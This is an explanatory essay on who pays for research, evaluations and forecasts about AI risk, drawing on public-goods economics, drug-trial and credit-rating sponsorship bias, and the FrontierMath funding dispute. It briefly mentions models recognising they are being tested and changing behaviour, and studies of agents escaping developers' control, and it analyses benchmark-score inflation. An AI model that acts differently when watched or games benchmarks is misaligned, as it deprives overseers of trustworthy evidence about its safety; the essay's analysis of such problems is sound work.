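# Who pays for public information about AI risk, and how funding shapes it

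## What information about AI risk is a public good, and who can pay for it?

Information about AI risk is evidence about the harm that artificial intelligence systems could do, how likely that harm is, and how well the people who build the systems guard against it. Governments use it to write rules, businesses use it to choose products, and AI companies (the developers of the most capable models, also called frontier labs) use it to decide what to release. Much of it is free to read, so someone other than the reader often pays the people who produce it.

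The information comes in three main forms: research, evaluations and forecasts. Research looks for general facts about AI and its dangers. For example, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, found in 2025 that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.) An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its developer controls its risks. METR's Frontier Risk Report, for instance, was a pilot assessment of the danger that agents working inside AI companies escape their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. A forecast attaches a probability or a date to something that has not happened yet, such as a 15 percent chance that an AI-run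 cyberattack shuts down a national power grid before 2030. Each form can inform the others. For example, METR's *Why donate?* describes its research on task length as central to forecasts of when AI will transform the world.

### Public goods and free riding

Economists call something a public good if it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less of it for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily keep it from people who have not paid. Street lighting is an example. The economist Paul Samuelson defined non-rivalry mathematically in 1954, describing a collective good as one where each person's consumption causes "no subtraction from any other individual's consumption". Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* traces the two-part definition to Richard Musgrave, who first used it in 1969, though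 textbooks tend to credit Samuelson with the whole idea.

Information is non-rival, since a million people can read the same report without using it up. It is also hard to keep from people who haven't paid for it. Arrow (1962) pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that any single buyer can undercut the seller, because copying information costs little or nothing. Patents and similar laws help only in part, because anyone who uses information productively reveals some of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Safety findings probably leak faster than most information. If a bank abruptly drops an AI model after reading a confidential report, its competitors can infer roughly what the report contained.

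The owner of a finding can still keep it private, and sometimes should. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cautions against publishing everything about an assessment, at least immediately. So information about AI risk is non-rival from the start but becomes a full public good only when someone releases it.

Suppose an evaluation costs $1 million and its result is worth $10,000 to each of 1,000 organisations. Together they would gain $10 million, but an organisation that bought the evaluation alone would spend $1 million to get $10,000. If all 1,000 paid $1,000 each, each would come out $9,000 ahead. But an organisation that paid nothing while the other 999 paid would come out $10,000 ahead, because it could still read the published result and the budget would be only 0.1% smaller.

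Musgrave described free riding in a 1939 footnote, which Desmarais-Tremblay calls the first clear account in English. When many people share the cost of a service, any one of them can pay less without noticeably reducing the service or provoking the others. If they all do so, the service shrinks. Musgrave argued in 1941 that requiring everyone to agree first would not solve the problem, because the same temptation to pay less means they will never vote unanimously.

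Charging readers creates a different problem. If the producer sells the result for $2,000 a copy, the first buyer can forward it to everyone else. A contract could prevent forwarding, but then a small charity that values the result at $500 would go without it, even though another copy would cost nothing. Arrow argued more generally that people make the best use of existing information when it is free apart from the cost of passing it on, but that a price of zero gives nobody a reason to produce it.

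The gap between what information is worth to everybody and what its producer earns from it also lowers its quality. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this for benchmarks, the standard sets of test items used to compare AI models. Let B be a benchmark's validity (how informative its scores are), V(B) the value of that validity to everybody, and C(I) the cost of investing I in it. Society does best by maximising V(B) − C(I). A private producer captures only a fraction α of the value, so it maximises αV(B) − C(I) and stops investing sooner. If another $100,000 of work would be worth $400,000 to all users, a producer that captures a tenth of that would get back only $40,000, so it will not do the work.

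Tests also have to be paid for repeatedly. A test item distinguishes between models only while its difficulty is close to what the best models can manage, so old items become useless as models improve. Esposito and Zhang argue that replacing them requires ever scarcer and more expensive experts. Their evidence on what such experts earn comes from micro1, a company that recruits them for AI work and would benefit if people accepted the conclusion. The argument about underinvestment does not depend on those data.

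Someone may still pay for the $1 million evaluation. Purely selfish people would free ride, but Musgrave thought it as unrealistic to assume pure egoism as pure altruism, and some people do donate. A government can also tax all 1,000 organisations and buy the evaluation on their behalf. Sometimes one party has enough at stake to cover the whole cost. If an AI company expects a reassuring result to bring in $3 million of new contracts, it will spend the $1 million, and everyone else can read the result for free. This solves the free-rider problem, but the company paying for the evaluation wants a reassuring answer, whereas the 1,000 organisations wanted an accurate one.

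### Why readers have to trust the producer

That conflict matters more because readers usually cannot tell a good evaluation from a bad one. This problem is partly common to all information. Arrow observed that buyers do not know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. With AI risk, readers often still cannot judge a report's worth after they have finished it.

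Economists call a product like this a credence good, meaning that the buyer may be unable to judge its quality even after using it. By contrast, in the examples from *The Economics of Credence Goods* by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, a shopper can inspect clothes before buying them and can judge a wine after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, and car repair is the usual illustration. The car runs again, but its owner does not know whether it needed the new part, or whether the mechanic fitted one. Such doubts have some basis, since a Swiss study cited in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) found that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were.

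A report that found no dangerous abilities in a new AI model is hard to check. The model may have none, but the testers may also have had too little time or chosen tasks that would not have brought the abilities out. Or the model may have recognised that it was being watched and changed its behaviour, a problem for evaluators that Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes. A year without a disaster would not settle the matter, because a dangerous model may simply not have been misused. Individual forecasts are no easier to check, since a 15 percent chance is compatible with the event either happening or not.

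Esposito and Zhang write a benchmark score as s = q + ξ + ε/B. Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is any systematic bias in the test, and ε is random noise, which affects the score more when the validity B is lower. Readers see only s, so they cannot tell how much of it is quality and how much is bias.

Other trades have partial remedies for this. In the model of Dulleck and Kerschbamer, experts have reason to behave honestly if customers can verify the service they received, or if the law holds experts liable for inadequate work, provided that some other conditions hold. Many countries also separate doctors from pharmacies, so that the person who prescribes a drug does not profit from selling it. In AI evaluation, verification is difficult when the model and the test materials are confidential, and liability is hard to apply when a danger the evaluator missed may never materialize. That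 leaves people to judge an assessment by its producer's reputation and by who paid for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) states that trustworthy risk assessments benefit from a lack of commercial and contractual ties to AI developers.

### The four payers

Donors, mostly foundations and wealthy individuals, want to advance a cause, which in this field is often preventing a danger that already worries them. They can give general support, which the recipient may spend on any of its work, or pay for a particular project. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that publishes data and research on where AI is heading. Its *Funders* lists general support as well as gifts for a public tracker of data centers and for research on robotics. Donors supply most of the budget at both Epoch AI and METR.

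AI companies want to know about problems in their products, and they want other people to believe that the products are safe. OpenAI says it invites outsiders to test its models to guard against blind spots, help validate its safety claims and build trust. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, also expects outside assessments to confirm safety claims or build confidence in them. Companies benefit from hearing bad news early and in private, but it can reduce sales if it becomes public. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) quotes an interviewee from a for-profit organisation on developers' hesitancy to highlight risks.

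Governments need evidence for regulation, purchasing and national security. The European AI Office, which helps enforce the European Union's AI law, pays METR for technical help assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. But governments do not always need to publish the evidence they buy, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes public reporting on government-led assessments as uncommon and limited. Governments also have policies to defend, and a ministry trying to attract AI investment may not welcome an alarming result.

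Customers want answers to their own questions. The investment firm Bridgewater has hired Epoch AI for consultations, and Sequoia Capital Global Equities has commissioned research from it on a trend in AI training. An investor generally wants such answers before other investors have them, which is a reason not to publish them. Subscribers to a newsletter or magazine are customers too, and they pay for what they like to read. Advertisers pay for the audience's attention, and the information matters to them only as a way to attract it.

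Some of the support evaluators need comes as access or computing power rather than money. An evaluator cannot test an unreleased model without access to it, and running large tests on a released one uses a lot of expensive computing power. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them (tokens are the units of text by which companies bill for the use of their models). This support gives a company some of the leverage that funding would, because the company can withdraw it. According to Axios, safety testing depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation. The same is true of embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI announced a pilot programme under that name in November 2026, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't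 be enough* (2026), it appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Many organisations combine several kinds of funding. Epoch AI has taken money from donors, AI companies, government bodies and investment firms. Before accepting a partner it asks, among other things, whether the work will be public and whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything publishable. It sometimes accepts work that won't be published, such as advice to governments on sensitive topics. It aims to charge at least what industry consultants charge and spends any profit mainly on its public research, so private customers help pay for a public good. Having several funders makes it easier to manage without any one of them, but Epoch AI still shares a financial interest with the AI industry because it invests part of its funds in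 semiconductor and AI stocks. It reasons that gains would give it more to spend in the futures where its work matters most.

### Where a payer can act

A payer can affect information about AI risk at four points. The earliest is question selection, or what gets studied at all. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas that it wants outside safety assessors to work on (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). An assessor who accepts the list may do excellent work on all four and never look at a fifth. Esposito and Zhang suspect that benchmarks are tilted mostly by the choice of which abilities to test, not by tampering with the scores. Factors other than money also narrow the questions. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found that outside evaluators concentrate on the best-known models, which leaves others with little scrutiny.

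Framing is the choice of comparison, headline and emphasis. If a model refuses 97 of 100 dangerous requests, a writer can accurately report either that it refuses nearly all of them or that it helps with 3 in every 100.

Contracts can include publication rights, which are terms on who may release, delay or cut a finding. According to Constantin, OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Publishing a weakness before anyone has repaired it can help attackers, so there is good reason for the delay. The delay also lets the company hear the findings first and prepare its reply.

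Finally, a funder can affect a result's credibility without doing anything. Readers who cannot check a result will trust it more or less depending on who paid for it, and an honest finding can suffer as much as a slanted one. By the autumn of 2026, the independence of AI evaluators had become a subject for national radio, in Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). METR even refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

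## How can a payer change the findings when nobody lies?

Payers decide what to study, what to compare it with, whom to hire and often what to release. Those decisions can bias the published evidence even if every sentence in it is true. Evaluators may also favour the client, because they want more work from it or have come to see things as it does. Researchers have measured several of these effects in medicine and finance, where companies have paid for judgements of their own products for decades.

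### Choosing the question and the comparison

When nobody pays to study a risk, readers can mistake the lack of findings for a sign of safety. Suppose an AI company pays for ten sound studies of whether its model refuses to help with biological weapons, and all find that it does. If nobody pays for a study of whether people become lonelier after months of talking to the model, someone who looks up its risks will find only reassuring results.

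A scoping review (a survey of what research exists on a topic) gathered 36 articles, found in searches up to September 2017, on how industry money affects research agendas. In 19 of them, researchers compared topics by funder and found that industry tends to favour products, processes and activities that can be sold. Another seven drew on companies' internal documents, which revealed strategies for steering whole fields towards topics that supported the companies' policy and legal positions. In the remaining ten, researchers who were surveyed or interviewed were generally aware that sponsorship could influence their priorities. The reviewers grouped the studies by theme and did not calculate an average effect.

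The food industry is one example. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues, which found that 40 percent of projects sponsored by food companies examined lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health and 10 percent examined highly processed food.

Counts like these cannot show that the money changed anyone's plans. A food company may fund scientists who already study exercise to do more of it. The difference hardly matters to readers, since there is more research on exercise either way. Internal documents are better evidence of intent, but only for the companies that wrote them. One comparison, however, *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017), reports no significant difference in topics between industry-funded and other cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. Few of those studies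 disclosed food-industry money, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

Once the question is settled, the payer can still choose an easy comparison. According to a 2006 overview cited in *The intersections of industry*, most industry-funded drug trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, with another of its own drugs, or with the same drug at a different dose. A doctor choosing between two companies' drugs learns little from a placebo trial, though a placebo is sometimes the right choice. For new antidepressants, the US drug regulator asks for placebo trials as well as trials against the standard treatment. An AI company could likewise truthfully report that its new model helps with fewer cyberattacks than its last one, even if a competitor's model helps with fewer still.

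### Choosing the evaluator and withholding results

Suppose five honest evaluators each measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Their tests are unbiased, meaning that the errors would average out to zero over many repetitions, but noisy, because each test covers only a sample of the possible requests. As in the earlier benchmark formula, but without systematic bias, each score is the true refusal rate q plus random noise with standard deviation σ (roughly, the size of a typical error). If the errors are independent and follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the highest of the five scores exceeds q by 1.16σ on average. By publishing only that score, a company can inflate the reported refusal rate by this amount on average without anyone making a false statement.

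If the model really refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests and σ is 2 percentage points, the published figure will average 92.3 percent. On average, the model will then appear to answer fewer than 8 in 100 dangerous requests harmfully, when the true number is 10. The published figure will be too low only if all five scores are, which happens 1 time in 32.

The gain grows slowly with the number of evaluators, from 0.56σ with two to 1.54σ with ten and 1.87σ with twenty. Larger tests reduce σ, and halving σ halves the gain in percentage points. The gain also shrinks when the evaluators share errors, for instance because they all use the same set of requests. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the gain with five evaluators is 1.16σ√(1 − ρ), or 0.82σ when ρ is 0.5.

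A company that can withhold results can bias the published findings with only one evaluator. Suppose many companies each commission one test and publish it only if the score exceeds what their own staff expected. If the staff's expectations are accurate, half the tests go unpublished, and the published half overstate the true scores by 0.80σ on average.

A reader who knew that four other reports existed could subtract 1.16σ from the best score. If the company released all five, the public could average them, and that average would have a standard deviation of 0.45σ, making it more precise than any single evaluator's score. But someone who sees one report usually cannot tell how many others there were.

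A company that buries four reports and publishes a fifth pays five fees. If evaluators differ in lasting ways, the company can instead read their earlier reports, hire the most lenient one and pay once. One evaluator might give its testers a month and another a week, or one might count a half-finished cyberattack as a warning and another as a failed attack. Critics of the bond market call this "rating shopping". Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that the practice has led agencies to rate debt too highly to win business, but doubts that banning it would make ratings accurate.

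Choices like this also affect which evaluators survive, even if no evaluator changes its standards. If companies renew 90 percent of their contracts with lenient evaluators each year and 60 percent of those with strict ones, after five years the lenient evaluators will have kept 59 percent of their original contracts and the strict ones 8 percent. Something similar may happen in financial auditing. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reviews research that found companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report.

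### Hoping for the next contract

An evaluator that sees strict competitors losing clients has a reason to soften its own reports. Without lying, it can move a worrying result from the summary to an appendix, or write that it found no evidence of a dangerous ability without stressing that it had only three days to look.

Let r be the extra chance of renewal that softening brings, V the value of the renewed contract to the evaluator, e the chance that someone exposes the softening, and C what exposure would cost. Softening pays on average when

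r × V > e × C.

In this invented example, softening the findings raises the chance of renewing a $2 million contract by 20 percentage points, for an expected gain of $400,000. If there is a 2 percent chance of exposure and exposure would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $200,000, so softening is profitable. It stops being profitable once the chance of exposure passes 4 percent. The table shows how the result changes with different numbers.

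| Situation | r | V | e | C | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does softening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | $2m | 2% | $10m | $400,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Smaller contract | 20% | $0.5m | 2% | $10m | $100,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Exposure more likely | 20% | $2m | 5% | $10m | $400,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Exposure more likely, but the client can easily switch evaluators | 50% | $2m | 5% | $10m | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
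| Exposure more likely, but the evaluator is new and has little reputation to lose | 20% | $2m | 5% | $3m | $400,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| Exposure more likely, but ten years away | 20% | $2m | 5% | $3.9m | $400,000 | $193,000 | Yes |

In the last row, exposure still costs $10 million, but only after ten years. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that loss counts for about $3.9 million today. Moore and colleagues likewise doubt that distant and uncertain penalties can outweigh an auditor's immediate reward for keeping a client. They add that people tend to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss, even if the gamble could lead to a much larger one. Critics of credit rating agencies, as *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) summarises them, argue that letting issuers pay distorts ratings to the extent that fear for reputation and fear of penalties fail to deter the agencies. Those two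 fears correspond to the right-hand side of the inequality.

The formula treats the evaluator as a single decision-maker, but the people inside it have different amounts at stake. A large audit firm can survive losing one client, but the career of the partner who runs that account may depend on it. At Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, the firm's leaders overruled an internal standards group's recommendations about the Enron account. Andersen collapsed along with Enron. So even the largest possible C, the loss of the whole firm, does not always deter the people inside it.

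### Moral seduction

Most evaluators probably never do this calculation. Moore and colleagues accept that some auditors cheat knowingly (US regulators found, for instance, that Andersen had conspired to hide accurate accounts at Waste Management), but they think unconscious bias is far more common. In the process they call "moral seduction", pressure to slant conclusions builds gradually, and most of the professionals affected do not notice.

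One way is through uneven scrutiny, in which people with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically. Suppose an AI model completes a dangerous task in three runs out of ten. An evaluator who hopes for a reassuring result may search the three successes for flaws, such as too many hints from the testers, and accept the seven failures without checking them. An evaluator who hopes for an alarming result may do the opposite, and both can believe they are being careful.

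People are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. This matters in auditing because the client prepares the accounts and the auditor only has to approve them. An outside reviewer of an AI company's own risk report is in much the same position.

The theory's most distinctive claim is that small concessions lead to larger ones. Moore and colleagues sketch how this could happen over four years. In the first year, an auditor lets through a practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was doubtful. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are covering up the violations, though neither set out to commit fraud.

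Laboratory evidence supports the idea that this influence can be unconscious. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that a connection with an interested party shifted people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants' private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said.

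The evidence from real audits is weaker. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on whether the client's power to hire and fire makes audits worse is only indirect, and that researchers dispute whether consulting fees bias auditors. Another scholar, Nelson, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. An experiment in Gujarat, India, later provided a more direct test by changing how auditors were chosen and paid.

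If the theory is right, harsher punishment will not help much, because evaluators who think they are objective do not expect to be punished. Investigators will also find little to punish, because auditors who sincerely believe their own conclusions do not write memos that prove deliberate corruption. At hearings in 2000, US financial regulators looked for such a memo or email, and the accounting industry replied that no one had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit.

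### Drug trials: bias, or better drugs?

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on whether findings depend on the payer. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). So if 60 of 100 other studies reported that a product worked, about 76 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, though the reviewers rated that evidence as low quality. Only four papers covered harmful side effects, too few to tell whether sponsored studies differed on them.

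In sponsored studies, the conclusions also matched the results only 0.83 times as often as in other studies. This points to framing, since such a mismatch arises in the writing. The methodological flaws on the usual checklist did not explain the difference in results. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

But a drug company may be good at picking drugs. If it pays for trials only when early results look promising, its trials will succeed more often than a university's, even without bias. The Cochrane review cannot rule this out, because the sponsored and independent studies often tested different products. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* cannot rule it out either. It found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials funded by industry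 alone and 80 percent of those with mixed funding, but companies may share the cost of their less certain projects.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same pairs of drugs under different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. With other funding, it did better in one trial out of three. A company's skill at picking good drugs cannot explain the difference, because every trial compared the same two drugs.

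The full analysis covered 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 treatment arms (groups of patients receiving one treatment). In each trial, Oostrom measured how much better a drug did than the placebo or, if there was none, than the least effective drug. A drug's advantage against the same comparator was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its manufacturer was involved in the trial. The average advantage was 0.35, so sponsorship added about 49 percent. Oostrom also found that companies fund more effective drugs and choose weaker comparators. Both practices widen the raw gap between sponsored and independent trials, but the 0.17 estimate excludes their effects.

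Sponsored trials also tend to come earlier in a drug's life, when lucky results may have helped it win approval. Allowing for time since approval lowered the estimate only to 0.14. Differences in dose, trial length and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness explained about 4 percent of the effect. That figure is very uncertain, and companies could have influenced trial features that nobody recorded.

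Most of the sponsorship effect probably comes from withholding trial results. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, and including them reduced the effect by 20 percent. Many more trials were missing, since results were available for only 23 percent of 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If each unpublished trial represents four like it, the reduction is about 50 percent. If the whole sample, published and unpublished, contains only a quarter of all trials, and the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, the reduction is about 90 percent. These estimates are rough, but they fit the finding that the sponsorship effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Other rules and habits changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

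Sponsorship seems to matter more for some treatments than for others. The effect was not statistically significant for antipsychotics alone, though they made up only a quarter of the data. In cardiovascular trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports practically no difference between the effects in industry-funded and other trials (a ratio of 1.01), but only 12 percent of the trials lacked industry funding. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, concludes from a case study that industry funding alone should not count as bias. That is a fair warning against dismissing a particular trial because of who paid for it, but it does not explain why the same drug does better, on average, when its maker is involved.

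### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Bond ratings are a cleaner example of a change in payer. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and until the 1970s investors paid for that judgement. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

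*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. The rise averaged about 20 percent of a rating category. In a summary of the paper, Jiang and colleagues estimated that this saved the issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

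Moody's rated the same bonds, so a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain why S&P's ratings caught up. S&P's ratings also rose only where its conflict of interest was greatest, on bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality. This pattern suggests that S&P raised its ratings to please its customers.

Ratings could also rise because issuers show confidential information to the agency they hire, and the agency learns that some companies are safer than they look. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default, and that their more optimistic ratings were associated with higher later profits at the rated companies. Comparing S&P with Moody's shows that S&P's ratings rose, but not whether the new ratings were too high.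 An agency that learns more from its clients could still favour the most valuable ones. On this evidence, issuer payment raised ratings, but it is less clear that it made them worse.

Later comparisons of issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings are mixed. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou found that S&P, which issuers pay, gave stricter and more accurate ratings than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, also paid by issuers, was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Investors can bias ratings too. The research in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) suggests that investor-paid raters favour their clients' investment positions, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors.

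Lucas blames poor skill more than fees. Between July 2007 and June 2009, almost nobody issued new bonds backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers), so S&P had almost no fees to win by rating them generously. Yet its ratings stayed too high. In April 2008, it still gave investment-grade ratings to 96 of the 292 bonds that analysts at the bank UBS expected to lose money. Lucas argues that because issuers had paid S&P for decades, it could earn money without being good at analysis, and so lacked the skill when it needed it. He judges the ratings partly against reports he wrote himself, although more of the bonds failed than UBS had predicted. The episode also fits moral seduction, because each downgrade meant admitting that an earlier rating was wrong, whether or not new fees were at stake.

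### What does not carry over to AI

None of these effect sizes applies directly to AI, so it would be wrong to cut an AI company's reported safety score by 49 percent or any other figure from psychiatry. Oostrom could measure the effect of sponsorship because different funders had tested the same pairs of drugs over several decades. AI companies replace their models within months, and few outsiders can test a model before its release, so there are rarely enough comparable tests to separate the payer's effect from other influences.

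Psychiatric trials also share a definition of success. Antidepressant trials measure the proportion of patients whose depression score falls by at least half, usually after eight weeks. AI evaluators have more freedom to choose the tasks, the time allowed and the result that counts as dangerous. Withholding results seems to have been the main problem in drug trials, but in AI the choice of question and comparison could matter more.

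Bonsall could also check ratings against later defaults. AI catastrophes are too rare for a similar check, which lowers e, the chance of exposure.

The direction of the bias can also differ between industries. A drug company wants its drug to work, whereas an AI company may want the same cybersecurity test to show customers that its model is capable and regulators that it is safe, so the result it prefers will depend on who is reading.

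The repeat-business model also applies to evaluators such as METR, which depend on AI companies for access rather than fees, if V stands for the value of being invited back.

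## What happens when AI companies pay for research and benchmarks?

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI wrote with more than 60 mathematicians. On the same day, Epoch AI revealed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The benchmark measures mathematical ability rather than danger, but people use such scores to judge how quickly AI is advancing and so how soon its dangers might arrive.

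### The FrontierMath contract

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. It also needed permission to make OpenAI's involvement public.

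Epoch AI asked OpenAI for permission to name it as a sponsor before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI did not agree until shortly before it launched its o3 model in December. Epoch AI's November paper therefore named no sponsor. OpenAI unveiled o3 on 20 December, and it solved 25.2 percent of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. That day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI added a footnote to the fifth version of its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The footnote did not disclose that OpenAI owned the problems or had seen most of the answers.

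In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the online forum LessWrong that the contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's funding. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that it should have pushed harder for the right to be open. The contract only partly explains why contributors did not know. Epoch AI says it was always free to tell them that an AI company was paying, but many of them never heard this.

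### Did OpenAI's access raise its score?

Critics also suspected that OpenAI had used the answers to improve o3's result. Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, called OpenAI's presentation of the model "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Epoch AI had only a verbal promise that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, went further and said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all.

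The difference between those two assurances matters because a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. Suppose a company has five versions of a model, each able to solve 25 percent of problems like these, and tries them all on a set of 180. Luck alone will move each score by about 3.2 percentage points up or down. Keeping the best-scoring version gains the company nearly 4 points on average, just as picking the best of five evaluators' reports would. That could decide a close comparison between two companies, but it is too small to raise a score from 10 percent to 25.

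Those two figures were in dispute by April 2025, when Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public. It solved about 10 percent of the problems. Even OpenAI's best released models solved only 15 to 19 percent, according to Crouse in *OpenAI’s o3*.

The gap has several innocent explanations. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that o3 scored over 25 percent with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a great deal of computing power on each problem. Dataconomy reported that OpenAI had also published a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, and that the public version of o3 ran on less computing power than the one OpenAI tested in December. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have had better software for running the model, and that it used an earlier set of 180 problems where Epoch AI used 290. The ARC Prize Foundation,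 which runs a separate reasoning test, found that the released o3 did much worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. So the drop from 25 to 10 percent is weak evidence of cheating. It is a good example of framing, because OpenAI advertised the 25 percent score but gave customers a model that scored closer to 10.

Epoch AI can check more directly whether access helps by keeping some of the answers from OpenAI. It explained this holdout set badly at first. Besiroglu wrote in January 2025 as though the set already existed and OpenAI had never seen it. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said the team was still developing it and could not vouch for OpenAI's score until it was ready. Epoch AI then clarified that OpenAI would see the set's 50 questions but not their solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh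 Lesson About the World of Tech*, accused Epoch AI of muddling the facts.

By 2026, FrontierMath had 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 48 in Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that OpenAI commissioned later. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290. In Tier 4, it had 28 problems with their solutions and had not seen the other 20. If access to the solutions helped, OpenAI's models should have done better on the problems whose solutions it had. The table gives the results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

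| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did worse on the problems OpenAI had seen, whereas cheating would have made them do better. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro's difference is not statistically significant in either case.

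These comparisons are too small to settle much. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 10-point difference runs from about −5 to +25, so access might have made no difference or a large one. The held-out problems in Tier 4 may also be easier, which would hide any advantage from access. A better check would be to give the same problems to a competitor's model, whose developer has seen none of the solutions. If that model showed the same gap between the two groups, the difficulty of the problems would explain it. Both models in the table came long after the version of o3 that scored 25.2 percent, so the results cannot show how OpenAI obtained that score. Epoch AI has admitted the failure to disclose, but nobody has shown that OpenAI inflated its result.

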